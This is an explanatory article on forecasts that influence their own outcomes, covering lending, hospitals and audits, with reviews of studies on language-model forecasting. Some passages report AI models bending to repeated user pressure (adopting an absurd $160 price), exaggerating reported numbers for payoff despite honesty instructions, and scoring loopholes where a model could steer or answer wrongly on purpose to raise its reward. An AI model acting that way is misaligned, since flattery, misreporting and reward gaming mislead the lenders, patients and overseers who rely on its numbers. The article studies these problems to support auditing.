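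A schedule of probabilities would prevent both mistakes. It would list a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 60% either way for the others. The hospital could then see who benefits. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models of this kind, which predict outcomes under each possible treatment.

They also explain how to interpret changes in discrimination. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats high-risk patients, a fall suggests that the model helped. If it used to treat everyone and now treats only high-risk patients, a fall suggests harm. This method assumes that the model divides patients into two groups and that the mix of patients stays the same, so it is only a rough guide for a real hospital.

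### What can be learned without random assignment

If a hospital judges a model by deaths or heart attacks instead of accuracy, comparing the numbers before and after the model's introduction can mislead, because other treatments may change at the same time and outcomes may already have been improving. In the earlier version of their paper, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) therefore prefer a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to some randomly chosen doctors or care teams and not to others.

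Where nobody has run such a trial, a cut-off or an abrupt change in a formula can sometimes take its place. The Zillow updates give fairly good evidence that a published estimate moves asking prices. The Wisconsin cut-offs could have given similarly direct evidence about warnings, but too few pupils had scores close to them. Perdomo and colleagues would have needed about 7,000 pupils near the cut-off, nearly four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of five points.

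Even a precise estimate at a cut-off applies only to people near it. A pupil with a very low score might gain much more from a warning, or nothing. The comparison could also overstate the total benefit. If a counsellor shifts time from moderate-risk pupils to high-risk ones, the graduation rate will jump at the cut-off even if no more pupils graduate overall.

Similarly, everyone in the Zillow comparison could see some estimate, so the updates can't show what house prices would be if Zillow published none. Fu and colleagues also take as given which homes come on the market, so their method would miss any effect of high estimates on owners' decisions to sell.

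No observational method can measure outcomes that a system never allows to happen. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule under which patients with a predicted survival chance below 10% are denied life support from a machine that adds oxygen to the blood. The technology might improve until it could save many of these patients, but the hospital's records would not show this because none of them would have received it.

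## Experiments on language models that state probabilities

A researcher can put a case to a language model many times, changing one detail each time, to test whether the model gives the same probability for the same evidence, whatever the probability will be used for. Hospital records, by contrast, can't be used to observe how patients would have fared under a treatment they didn't receive.

Some changes, such as a higher interest rate in the loan example, should move a performative forecast. But the forecast should stay the same if the lender merely mentions that a default would cost the branch manager a bonus, because nothing about the applicant has changed. Belief distortion is a shift in a model's stated probability when the stakes change but the evidence does not.

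### The same evidence with different stakes

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) measured belief distortion in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. A company that must keep customer data on its own computers might choose models of this size. The researchers took ten cases from each of 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education, and wrote each one out in prose. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has no scholarship and has passed none of nine courses. Each model gave five estimates of the student's chance of dropping out, without being told what they were for, and the average served as its reference belief.

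The model then gets the same description in a new conversation, along with the costs of two mistakes. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The model states a probability again and decides whether to intervene. With these costs, it should intervene if the probability is at least 100/(100 + 1,000), or 9.1%. The researchers vary the costs and present the decision in eight ways, including as insurance and as a bet, which produces 16,000 prompts.

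Belief distortion is the average size of the gap between the two beliefs:

distortion = average of |p′ − p₀|,

where p₀ is the reference belief and p′ is the probability stated alongside the decision. A model's answers vary a little each time, so this average would be above zero even if the stakes had no effect. Yamin and colleagues estimate how large it would then be:

floor = √(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₀²/5).

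Here σ₁ is the spread of repeated answers when the stakes are present, and σ₀ is the spread without them. The second is divided by five because the reference belief averages five answers. The factor √(2/π), about 0.8, turns the spread of a bell-shaped distribution into an average distance. If both spreads are five percentage points, the floor is 4.4 points. The excess distortion is then

excess = √(distortion² − floor²),

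or zero if the floor is larger. A measured shift of 15 points leaves an excess of 14.3, and a shift of six points leaves 4.1. The correction is approximate, partly because models tend to give round numbers.

Before any training, the excess was 16 to 24 points when the models gave only a probability and an action, and 10 to 27 points when they reasoned first or saw a worked example. Errors of that size would badly distort a price. For example, if the stakes raised an estimate of 11.4% by 16 points, the lender would charge 44.6% interest instead of 18.5%, and 21.9% of borrowers would default.

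Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned each model to repeat its own reference belief and choose the action that followed from it. When they trained the models to do this in short answers, the excess fell to between 2 and 12 points. On five datasets kept out of training, the distortion was two to three times as large as on the datasets used in training, but still smaller than before training. Describing the costs in an unfamiliar way added at most two points. Training the models to write out their reasoning worked less consistently, and did little for two of the larger models, which already kept their beliefs fairly stable when they reasoned.

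The models' decisions were harder to fix. Before training, a quarter to a half of the short-answer decisions contradicted the probability in the same response. After short-answer training, the models still made this mistake 16% to 43% of the time when the payoffs had an unfamiliar structure. These contradictions matter less to a lender whose software sets the rate from the stated probability alone. For such a lender, the larger distortion on new subjects is more worrying.

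Stable beliefs can still be wrong. The training never used real outcomes as targets, and a model that answered 30% for every applicant would have no distortion.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models could detect missing information, by replacing one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Untrained models giving short answers correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases, and training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. A lender's model needs the related skill of detecting that the interest rate is missing. The experiment doesn't test that skill, because a missing cost affects only the decision, while a missing interest rate leaves the probability itself undefined.

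The wording of a probability can also change what a model advises. Telling a model that 88.6% of similar borrowers repay gives it the same information as telling it that 11.4% default. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that switching between such descriptions often moved models' recommendations into or out of "uncertain", though it rarely turned a yes into a no. Stating both probabilities reduced the disagreement to about the level from asking the same question twice.

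### Whether one belief explains many answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment would have the higher average result. Three questions asked for a probability in some form, and 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decision questions came in sets of three that were worded differently but called for the same choice. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability was above 20%, to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet that wins four points or loses one.

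If a model holds one belief about each case, a single hidden number z should predict all its answers. For the decisions, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z,

with separate values of a and b for each question. They inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. With the best models, the answer to one plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so a lender using a strong model probably doesn't need an elaborate set of questions to get its estimate.

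A model could rank cases well and still distort its beliefs. For example, if it added ten points to every probability whenever someone mentioned costs, the cases would stay in the same order. Smolin and Wilder therefore also estimated the belief at which each model switched to acting. For GPT-5.6 Terra, that belief was close to the instructed threshold in all three forms of the question. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet. The distortion Yamin and colleagues found in small models is therefore probably less severe in the strongest ones, but none of the three domains was lending.

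Even a coherent model can give the same applicant different probabilities when asked more than once. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each attempt. About half the variation in those probabilities came from differences in the reasoning between attempts. If single answers typically vary by six points, averaging five answers from the same attempt reduces the variation only to about 4.6 points, while averaging one answer from each of five separate attempts reduces it to 2.7.

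### Predicting defaults and loan outcomes

Yang (2024) ran an early test of loan forecasting in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models*, using GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Yang gave it the details of 10,000 three-year loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, and asked whether each would be repaid or charged off, meaning the lender would give up on collecting it. The actual charge-off rate was 12.3%.

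| Prompt | Predicted charge-offs | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as the borrower | 1.7% | 0.505 |
| Answer as a credit expert | 36.1% | 0.546 |
| Expert, with the platform's averages | 27.6% | 0.553 |
| Also with a conventional model's prediction | 20.0% | 0.585 |
| Also reasoning step by step | 30.1% | 0.620 |
| Four imaginary experts in discussion | 36.3% | 0.627 |

Yang suggests that GPT-3.5, playing the borrower, gave the answer that would look good, as people sometimes do in surveys. But the prompts asked for a yes or no, not a probability. If every borrower had a 12.3% chance of default, an ideal forecaster answering yes or no would predict that all of them would repay. The 1.7% rate of predicted charge-offs is therefore weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the discrimination of 0.505, which is barely better than random guessing.

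The better prompts improved the ranking, but with them GPT-3.5 predicted up to three times as many charge-offs as occurred. Much of the improvement came after Yang added the conventional model's prediction to the prompt, and that model's discrimination was 0.643. GPT-3.5 contributed a little extra information about the return on each loan. But a lender that treated GPT-3.5's 36.3% as a default rate would turn away people who were likely to repay.

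Yang also asked what would have happened at different interest rates, which is the question that a schedule of probabilities answers. The new rates averaged 0.2 points below the real ones, although individual rates typically moved up or down by 2.8 points. GPT-3.5 predicted that charge-offs would fall from 12.3% to 9.7%. In the Chinese and Mexican trials, each extra point of interest raised losses or defaults by about 0.1 points. If the same effect held here, cutting every rate by 2.8 points would prevent only about 0.3 defaults per 100 loans, far fewer than GPT-3.5 predicted.

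Part of the drop seems to come from mistakes in the answers. The prompt included each loan's real outcome, and when the interest rate was raised, GPT-3.5 predicted repayment for about 15% of the loans that had been charged off. A borrower who defaulted at a lower rate shouldn't repay at a higher one. The opposite mistake, predicting a charge-off for a repaid loan when the rate was lowered, occurred only 0.4% of the time, so the errors pushed the predicted default rate down. GPT-4o made neither mistake on 10,000 loans, but that doesn't show that it correctly estimated the size of the effect.

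Newer models have estimated other kinds of rates more accurately. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimate how often an AI agent succeeded on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The estimates were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average. Most of this accuracy depended on having the agents' names, and a lender's model has no comparable information about an unknown applicant. Even a five-point error is large for a loan. If the true default rate is 11.4%, an estimate five points too low would put the break-even interest rate at about 12%, and an estimate five points too high would put it at about 26%.

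The models were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found a similar problem in GPT-4o's forecasts of monthly stock returns. Its 80% ranges contained the actual return about 69% of the time, while ranges taken directly from past data did so 78% of the time. If a lender based its safety margin on a model's stated range, the margin would probably be too small.

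### Prices that follow the user's suggestion

A user may also change a model's number just by proposing another one. For *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef collected more than 350,000 recommended prices for a premium T-shirt from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended about $64 on average and GPT about $57.

When the prompt included a suggested price from the start, both models' prices moved towards it if it was plausible. A suggestion of $78 raised Claude's average by about $6, and one of $70 raised GPT's by about $11. An absurd suggestion of $1,000 had almost no effect on Claude's price and added less than $6 to GPT's. Claude's price also moved more when the source was credible. It fell by about $8 when the consulting firm McKinsey suggested $52, but by less than $3 when an intern did.

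Suggestions had a much larger effect after the model had answered. The researchers asked whether it was sure and repeated the suggested price, up to five times if necessary. Claude adopted $78 in 97.5% of conversations after one challenge. It adopted $160, which is far too high for the product, in 13% of conversations after one challenge and 83% by the end. GPT adopted suggestions less often, ending at $70 in 68% of conversations and never at $160. In one exchange, Claude first recommended $48, then switched to $160 at an intern's suggestion and wrote a new argument for selling the shirt as a luxury.

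A consultant's suggestion might reasonably count as evidence about a price, but repeating it adds no further evidence. The experiment concerned prices with no single correct answer, so it doesn't show how much such suggestions would change a stated probability of default. As a precaution, a lender could still ask for the probability in a new conversation that includes the applicant's file but doesn't mention what the loan officer hopes for.

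### Training on questions with known answers

Developers have improved calibration by rewarding models with proper scoring rules on questions that have already been settled. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model and the Brier score. An answer without a readable probability received the worst possible score, 1. A gentler version gave it 0.25, the same score as for stating 50%.

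*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compared five rewards for training GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. The researchers trained it on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. They measured calibration error by sorting the forecasts into ten bands and averaging the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

| Training reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
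|---|---|---|
| None | 0.186 | 11.0 points |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 4.3 points |
| Brier | 0.165 | 5.7 points |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 5.4 points |
| Beta, weighted towards low probabilities | 0.168 | 4.5 points |
| Beta, weighted towards 50% | 0.173 | 9.5 points |

Since 28.5% of the test events happened, a forecaster who stated 28.5% every time would get a Brier score of 0.204. Training with the Brier score roughly doubled the model's advantage over that forecast. The reward that concentrates on low probabilities might suit loans, because most borrowers have a low risk of default, but it did no better overall than the logarithmic reward. The main comparison used a single training run for each reward, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

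*AlphaBet* trained the model GLM-4.5-Air both to search for evidence and to state probabilities, using 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model could search only news published before each forecast date, and it forecast most events on several dates. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of new questions and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These scores are higher than those in the table because many questions had more than two possible answers.

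A common setting in the training algorithm can make a model learn the wrong probabilities even when the scoring rule is proper. The algorithm has the model answer each question several times, then makes the answers that beat the group's average score more common. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and the model's answers cluster around 10%. A small difference between two answers changes the Brier score about nine times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Dividing by the spread removes this ninefold difference, so cases where the event happens get a ninth of their proper weight relative to cases where it doesn't. By the formula in *AlphaBet*, this turns odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 81, so training pulls the model towards about 1%. Both *AlphaBet* and the comparison of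 five rewards leave out the division. A developer training a model on loan defaults should do the same, or the model would learn to state risks that are far too low.

None of these forecasts could affect the outcomes used to score them. The events were over before training began, and in the comparison of five rewards, the system that recorded each outcome had no access to the forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that published forecasts can influence their outcomes in markets. The improved scores are good evidence that training helps when a forecast has no influence on the outcome, but they don't show that training would help a lender that sets rates from the forecast.

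### When a model influences its own score

One training method does let the model influence the event it forecasts. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model answers a question and states its confidence q that the answer is correct. With c = 1 for a correct answer and c = 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)².

With the second part alone, a model could get a perfect calibration score by giving a deliberately absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. The first part closes this loophole. If an answer has probability s of being correct and the model reports s, the average reward is s − s(1 − s) = s². An answer that is 60% likely to be right therefore earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns nothing.

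*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one could reopen the loophole. The same 60% answer would then earn about −0.07, so the model would score higher by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

This solution doesn't work for the loan, because it requires that the stated confidence not affect whether the answer is correct. If a developer copied the formula and added a reward of 1 for each repaid loan, an honest 11.4% would earn 0.785 on average and a false 0% would earn 0.88, so the extra reward would strengthen the incentive to understate the risk.

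### A missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested what probability a language model gives when told that its own forecast will change the chance of the event. Two 2026 studies come close.

In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) explained to three models how investors' beliefs move prices and how prices affect companies. The models then forecast whether the American stock market would rise or fall in each month of two past booms and crashes. Adding the full explanation and company earnings to five years of price history raised GPT-5's accuracy from 53% to 59%, but adding them to three years of history lowered it from 55% to 51%. Each figure is based on 144 months and has a standard error of about four percentage points, so chance could explain much of the difference. Park told the models that investors affect markets, but the models' own forecasts could not affect prices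 from decades ago. Park leaves testing a forecaster that takes part in the market to future work.

In the other study, the stated number affects what someone does but doesn't change the true number. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, showed models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to send a message to a receiver who would act on it. The receiver wanted to match the true number, but the model was assigned a payoff that was highest if the receiver chose a number a fixed amount above it. Models typically reported the true number plus that amount. Telling them to be honest instead of maximising their payoff made almost no difference. A receiver who knew the size of the exaggeration could subtract it, but a lender who didn't know it would overcharge. If the true number were 11.4% and the model added eight points, the lender would charge 30%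 instead of 18.5%.

The missing experiment could use invented cases like those in the table, where the right answer is known. The researcher would give a model the rules for how people react, tell it who will use its number, and ask for a single probability.

| What the model is told | Self-consistent forecast | Forecast that ignores its influence | Forecast with the best Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
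| Nobody will read the number, and the loan rate stays at 8% | 7.2% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| A lender will set a break-even rate from it | 11.4% | 7.2% | 0% |
| The same, but the lender's funds cost 3% instead of 5% | 9.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
| A hospital will give more help as the stated risk rises | 16.7% | 25% | 25% |

The hospital's patients have a 25% risk of readmission without help, and each percentage point of stated risk lowers the true risk by half a point. This case would catch a model that raises its stated probability whenever someone mentions influence. The loan cases are also needed because only they distinguish a model that overlooks its influence from one that exploits it to get a better score. Another version could mention the branch manager's bonus, which should not change the 11.4%.

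A wrong answer might also come from bad arithmetic, so the researcher should first ask for the default rate at several fixed interest rates. If the model gets those right but then states 7.2%, it has overlooked the effect of its own forecast. If it instead states something close to 0%, it may be steering, especially if this happens only when the prompt mentions a Brier score. The bank-run example would also test how models choose among forecasts that would each come true, since 10% and 90% earn the same score there.

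If single answers vary by about five percentage points, the experiment would need only around 22 answers to each version for an 80% chance of telling an average of 7.2% from one of 11.4%. A more realistic version would replace the equations with records from a pricing trial, so that the model had to infer how borrowers react. Running the test before and after training on settled questions would also test Hudson's warning that training on past events may not prevent steering later.

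## How to audit a forecaster whose numbers set prices

Invented cases can show whether a model accounts for its own influence. A lender or regulator also needs to know whether the forecasts already setting prices are accurate. The usual check is calibration, but it would pass the lender that states a 52.6% chance of default and charges 121.5% interest, and fail a hospital whose warnings prevent readmissions.

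A calibration check leaves out refused applicants, so it can't show whether the lender misjudged their risk. Suppose the lender states a 35% default risk for a group of applicants who are in fact like the one in the invented loan, and refuses them. At an interest rate of 61.5%, the break-even rate for a 35% risk, 28.6% of them would have defaulted, and at 18.5% interest, 11.4% would have. Lenders often fill this gap with reject inference, which means they guess the missing outcomes from those of accepted applicants with similar files. But if the lender refuses everyone above a fixed risk score, no accepted applicant has a similar file, and the lender has to extrapolate from applicants with lower scores.

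### The steps of an audit

| Step | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Log the estimate, the loading and the price separately | Caution or profit hidden in the estimate |
| Give the model the same evidence with different stated uses | Belief distortion |
| Vary prices at random within a narrow band | How strongly the price changes the outcome |
| Compare forecasts for other prices with outcomes at those prices | False forecasts for prices the lender seldom charges |
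| Ignore the forecast when treating a small random group | Forecasts that do harm and warnings that work |
| Lend to a few applicants the model would refuse | Overstated risks that no loan would ever test |

For each applicant, the log should hold the evidence given to the model, the stated probability and the price it is conditional on, the loading, the final price, the applicant's decision and the eventual outcome. The final price alone doesn't reveal the estimate. The invented lender would charge about 22.9% whether it stated an honest 13.2% and openly added a two-point loading, or stated a padded 14.6% and added nothing. In both cases 13.2% of borrowers would default, so an auditor who saw only prices and defaults couldn't tell the two apart.

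An auditor also needs recorded forecasts to measure the forecasts' effects, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, but the records aren't always enough. If a forecast varies smoothly with the applicant's file and has no random component, the auditor may not be able to separate its effect from the effect of the facts in the file. Forecasts that jump between bands are easier to study, which is why the cut-offs in Wisconsin's dropout warnings were useful.

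The test that varies the stated use of the forecast matters mainly for language models. An ordinary scoring model uses only the fields its developers chose, so a remark about a manager's bonus can't affect it. A language model processes everything in its prompt, which is how a mention of costs could shift the estimates in Yamin and colleagues' tests. The auditor should use real files, run each version of the prompt several times in new conversations, and keep the interest rate the same throughout.

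### How many loans a price experiment needs

Past prices are a poor guide to what a different price would do, because institutions usually charge riskier people more. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (Verschuren, 2022) addresses this problem in a study of how premium changes affect whether a Dutch car insurer's customers leave. One of its methods pairs customers who were about equally likely to get a particular premium change, when only one of them got it. This works if the insurer's records include everything that influenced both the premium and the customer's decision, and if each customer had some chance of getting each change. Assigning premium changes at random meets both conditions, but an insurer that sets premiums by a fixed formula may not meet the second.

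Suppose a lender randomly assigns similar borrowers to two interest rates. The number it needs in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × 2q(1 − q) ÷ (b × g)²,

where q is the usual default rate, b is the extra default per point of interest, and g is the gap between the two rates. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The table uses a default rate of 11.4%.

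| Gap between the rates | Needed per group if each point of interest adds 0.4 points of default | Needed per group if it adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 6,200 | 99,000 |
| 10 points | 990 | 15,800 |

In the Chinese trial the effect was about 0.1 points, and few lenders could measure one that weak with a narrow band of prices.

A lender may need only to rule out dangerous feedback, which takes far fewer loans than measuring the sensitivity precisely. At a stated risk of 11.4%, the sensitivity would reach 1 if each percentage point of interest added 0.75 percentage points to the default rate. If the two groups' interest rates were four points apart, their default rates would then differ by three points. If the true difference is 0.4 points, about 2,400 borrowers per group are enough to exclude a difference of three. The lender would then have good evidence that retraining near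 that forecast converges.

### Cost and fairness of random prices

If each of the 12,400 borrowers in the invented loan example borrows 100, charging half of them 16.5% and the other half 20.5% would cost the lender only about 200 on the 1.24 million lent.

The borrowers have more at stake. Compared with charging everyone 18.5%, the experiment causes about 50 more defaults in the group with the higher rate and prevents about 50 in the other. The total stays the same, but assigning rates by lottery changes who defaults. A wider gap between the rates is harder on each person who draws the higher one, but it involves fewer people. With rates ten points apart and 990 borrowers in each group, the lottery would shift only about 20 defaults from the lower-rate group to the higher-rate group, at the same cost to the lender.

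The lender could avoid charging anyone extra by randomising only discounts, as the Chinese lender did. If it charged 6,200 borrowers 14.5% and the rest the usual 18.5%, it would lose about 10,600. That seems a reasonable price for results it will use for years. But the experiment wouldn't show what happens above the usual rate, where the feedback may be stronger.

Random assignment is clearly fairer than most pricing rules in one way, because the assigned rate can't depend on race, sex or neighbourhood. But two people with identical files pay different amounts, and the lender should be able to explain why.

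### Testing prices the lender seldom charges

Once a lender has randomised its prices, it can use the same records to estimate what many other pricing rules would have done. This is called off-policy evaluation. It weights outcomes in the same way as Chen and colleagues' score for randomised prices. To estimate the default rate at a price a, the lender calculates

(1/n) × the sum, over borrowers who paid a and defaulted, of 1 ÷ (chance of charging a).

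Suppose 10,000 borrowers each had a one in 20 chance of being charged 15% interest, 500 of them were, and 50 of those defaulted. The auditor counts each default 20 times to account for the one in 20 chance, so the estimated default risk at that rate is 50 × 20 ÷ 10,000, or 10%. Chance typically moves such an estimate by about 1.4 percentage points. If the model's schedule had put the default risk at 15%, the auditor would have good evidence that the forecast was false, even though the lender seldom charged that rate.

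*Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation* (Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich, 2026) shows how to get more from the same data. In its smallest example, an insurer with a standard price of 100 offers three identical customers random discounts of 10%, 20% and 30%. The first and third accept, paying 90 and 70, and the second declines. The basic method values the three discounts at 90, 0 and 70 per customer, and the zero comes from one person's refusal. If the insurer assumes that average revenue changes linearly with the discount, it can combine the three results to get estimates of about 63, 53 and 43.

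They tested the method on simulated customers buying travel insurance with their flights. The insurer normally added a 5% loading to the expected cost of claims, and randomly raised or lowered that loading by up to a fifth. Prices for a policy with expected claims of 100 ranged only from 104 to 106. The basic method needed twice as many customers to be as accurate as the version that combined results from neighbouring prices. A conventional model of demand stopped improving after about 50,000 customers, because it left out the traveller's destination and some interactions between customers' characteristics.

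The simulation also showed that a profit prediction can mislead auditors when the insurer makes it with the same demand model it used to choose prices. The prediction was too high because choosing the prices with the highest predicted profit favours those whose profit the model has overestimated. Günther and colleagues recommend judging the chosen prices on experimental data that were not used to choose them.

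Everything above concerns which customers buy. In the simulation, a customer's expected claims cost doesn't depend on the price, so the method wasn't tested on detecting an effect of price on risk. The same arithmetic works for defaults or claims, but they are rarer than purchases and take longer to observe. The method also can't be used for a price that no customer could have been charged, unless the auditor assumes how the outcome varies with price. In the simulation, errors grew noticeably once the adjustments went beyond the range the insurer had tried.

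### Holdout groups and refused applicants

An auditor can use a narrow band of prices to see what happens near the model's own price, and a holdout group to see what happens without the forecast. To form the holdout group, the institution picks a small share of people at random and treats them by a rule that ignores the model, while still recording the model's forecast for each person.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a stated readmission risk of 25%. It sends nurses to 900 of them, and 90 return. It treats the other 100, the holdout group, as it would have without the model, and 25 return. The holdout group shows that the forecast was right for patients without a nurse, and that the visits prevented about 135 of the 225 readmissions expected among the 900. An ordinary calibration check would have made the forecast look too high, because only 11.5% of all the patients returned.

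Gaining that knowledge leads to about 15 extra readmissions. If the hospital has too few nurses to visit everyone, it can instead draw lots among patients with similar forecasts, which doesn't reduce the number of visits. Withholding a treatment that doctors already know saves lives would be much harder to justify. With the radiotherapy model described earlier, the holdout patients would be better off, because they would get the treatment that others were denied because of the model's forecasts.

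A lender could charge everyone in its holdout group the same interest rate. If the lender that states a 52.6% chance of default charged this group 18.5% interest, the group's default rate would be 11.4%, and the harm would be obvious. If the lender instead varied its rates by a few points around 121.5%, the auditor would get the right slope for the invented borrowers but would have to extend that line by 100 points to find the better forecast. The lender should assign people to the holdout group before making any offer and record who declines, because a common rate will put off some safe applicants and attract some risky ones.

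To check its refusals, a lender has to lend to some of the people it would normally turn away. It might make 200 loans of 100 at 18.5%. If these applicants are like the invented borrower, 11.4% will default and the lender will break even. If their chance of default is 0.25 + 0.4r, where r is the interest rate, 32.4% will default and the lender will lose about 5,000. The lender can almost certainly tell from 200 loans which case it is in. In the second case, if the lender charged 50% instead, it would still lose 4,500, and 25 more borrowers would default.

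### An audit of 79,251 loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, December 2025) audits a large American online lending platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. It covers 79,251 three-year loans from 2019. The platform gave the researchers the repayment records, every variable its risk model used and its target return on each loan, but not the model's risk scores. For the first audit step, they therefore had much of the information about the loading but not the estimate.

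They therefore trained their own model on the same variables, without race or gender, as a stand-in for the platform's model. It ranked borrowers only moderately well, with a discrimination score of 0.665. The platform had estimated each borrower's probable race and gender, mainly from names.

| Group | Average annual rate | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% |
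| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Coots and colleagues tested a lending platform for unfair pricing by comparing its returns across groups. Different default rates alone don't show unfair pricing, because a lender can charge for risk. If the platform had judged every group's risk correctly and wanted the same return from each, its returns would have been about equal. It earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and 8.3% to 8.8% on loans to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, which should have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable than the others.

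The reconstructed model suggested a cause, since it understated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overstated women's. To check whether the platform's own model made similar mistakes, the researchers compared people who paid the same interest rate, since the platform's rates should rise with its scores. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

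Comparing people at the same rate is also a sensible precaution with performative forecasts, because a difference in price then can't explain the difference in default. Black borrowers paid 0.8 points more than White borrowers on average, but if they reacted to price as the Chinese borrowers did, that would account for less than 0.1 of the 2.7-point gap in default.

But the audit couldn't measure the platform's influence on defaults, because nobody had randomised the interest rates. Comparing profits also wouldn't detect a lender stuck at a harmful self-consistent forecast. The invented lender breaks even at default rates of both 11.4% and 52.6%, so a group charged 121.5% interest would look as fairly priced as one charged 18.5%.

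Coots and colleagues also couldn't establish why the scores were wrong. One possible reason they mention is that borrowers with the same income differ in whether friends or family can help them through a bad month. They could test prices but not refusals, since a refused applicant produces no profit or loss. Adding race and gender to the reconstructed model corrected its errors, but would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by three percentage points and raised Black borrowers' average rate by 0.8 points. American law also forbids lenders to use those characteristics.

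### Measuring how far a firm can steer people

An auditor with limited time needs to know which forecasters have enough influence to justify all these checks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, which is the most that a firm could change people's outcomes, on average, by changing its algorithm:

P = the maximum, over the actions f open to the firm, of the average of dist(z(u), z_f(u)).

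Here z(u) is what happens to person u now, z_f(u) is what would happen if the firm took action f, and dist is whatever measure of difference the auditor chooses.

Suppose the outcome for the invented loan is each borrower's chance of default, and the lender can state any risk up to its 30% limit. Lowering the stated risk from 11.4% to 0% would reduce the chance of default by 5.4 points, and raising it to 30% would increase the chance by 12.6 points. The lender's performative power is therefore 12.6 points. It would be 3.7 points if the borrowers reacted to interest only as strongly as the Chinese borrowers did. Unlike sensitivity, performative power covers the largest change the firm could make.

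The effect of any one action is a lower bound on a forecaster's influence, so an auditor can get a useful figure without trying every action. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with Google Search. In an experiment, consistently moving the top result down the page cut its traffic by as much as 66%. If 80% of the search visits to a shopping-comparison site come from Google, 70% of those come while the site is in the top two results, and the average effect there is four-fifths of 66%, then Google can influence about 30% of the site's traffic. The calculation assumes that one person's clicks don't affect another's. The equivalent assumption for loans fails if a lender is large enough for its rates to affect local spending and jobs.

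The gain a firm can make by steering is at most a constant times its performative power, so a firm with none can improve its score only by learning. For a firm with very little, an ordinary calibration check is probably enough to audit its forecasts for the people it accepts. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a monopoly has the most power, personalised predictions increase a firm's power, and two competing firms with identical services have none. Competition might not protect borrowers if both firms bought forecasts produced by the same model.

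### What the law required in late 2026

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that turns down a consumer to say so within 30 days of a completed application. The lender must also give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Someone who accepts a counter-offer at a higher rate doesn't count as refused. But if the higher rate is based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act generally requires a separate notice about the pricing or a disclosure of the applicant's credit score.

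These notices give reasons about the applicant, such as low income or missed payments. Neither law requires a lender to say how much of the stated risk comes from its own interest rate. In the steeper version of the invented loan, the lender's rates make the applicant too risky to accept, and a notice that mentioned only the applicant's income would leave that out.

Lenders that use language models to write such reasons should also check the text. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave Microsoft's Phi-2 the four main factors behind a credit score and told it whether each one raised or lowered the risk. In a case they audited, the model described three factors as raising the risk when the scoring system had counted them as lowering it. An applicant who received that explanation would have tried to fix the wrong things. Phi-2 is old and has only 2.7 billion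 parameters, so newer models may well do better.

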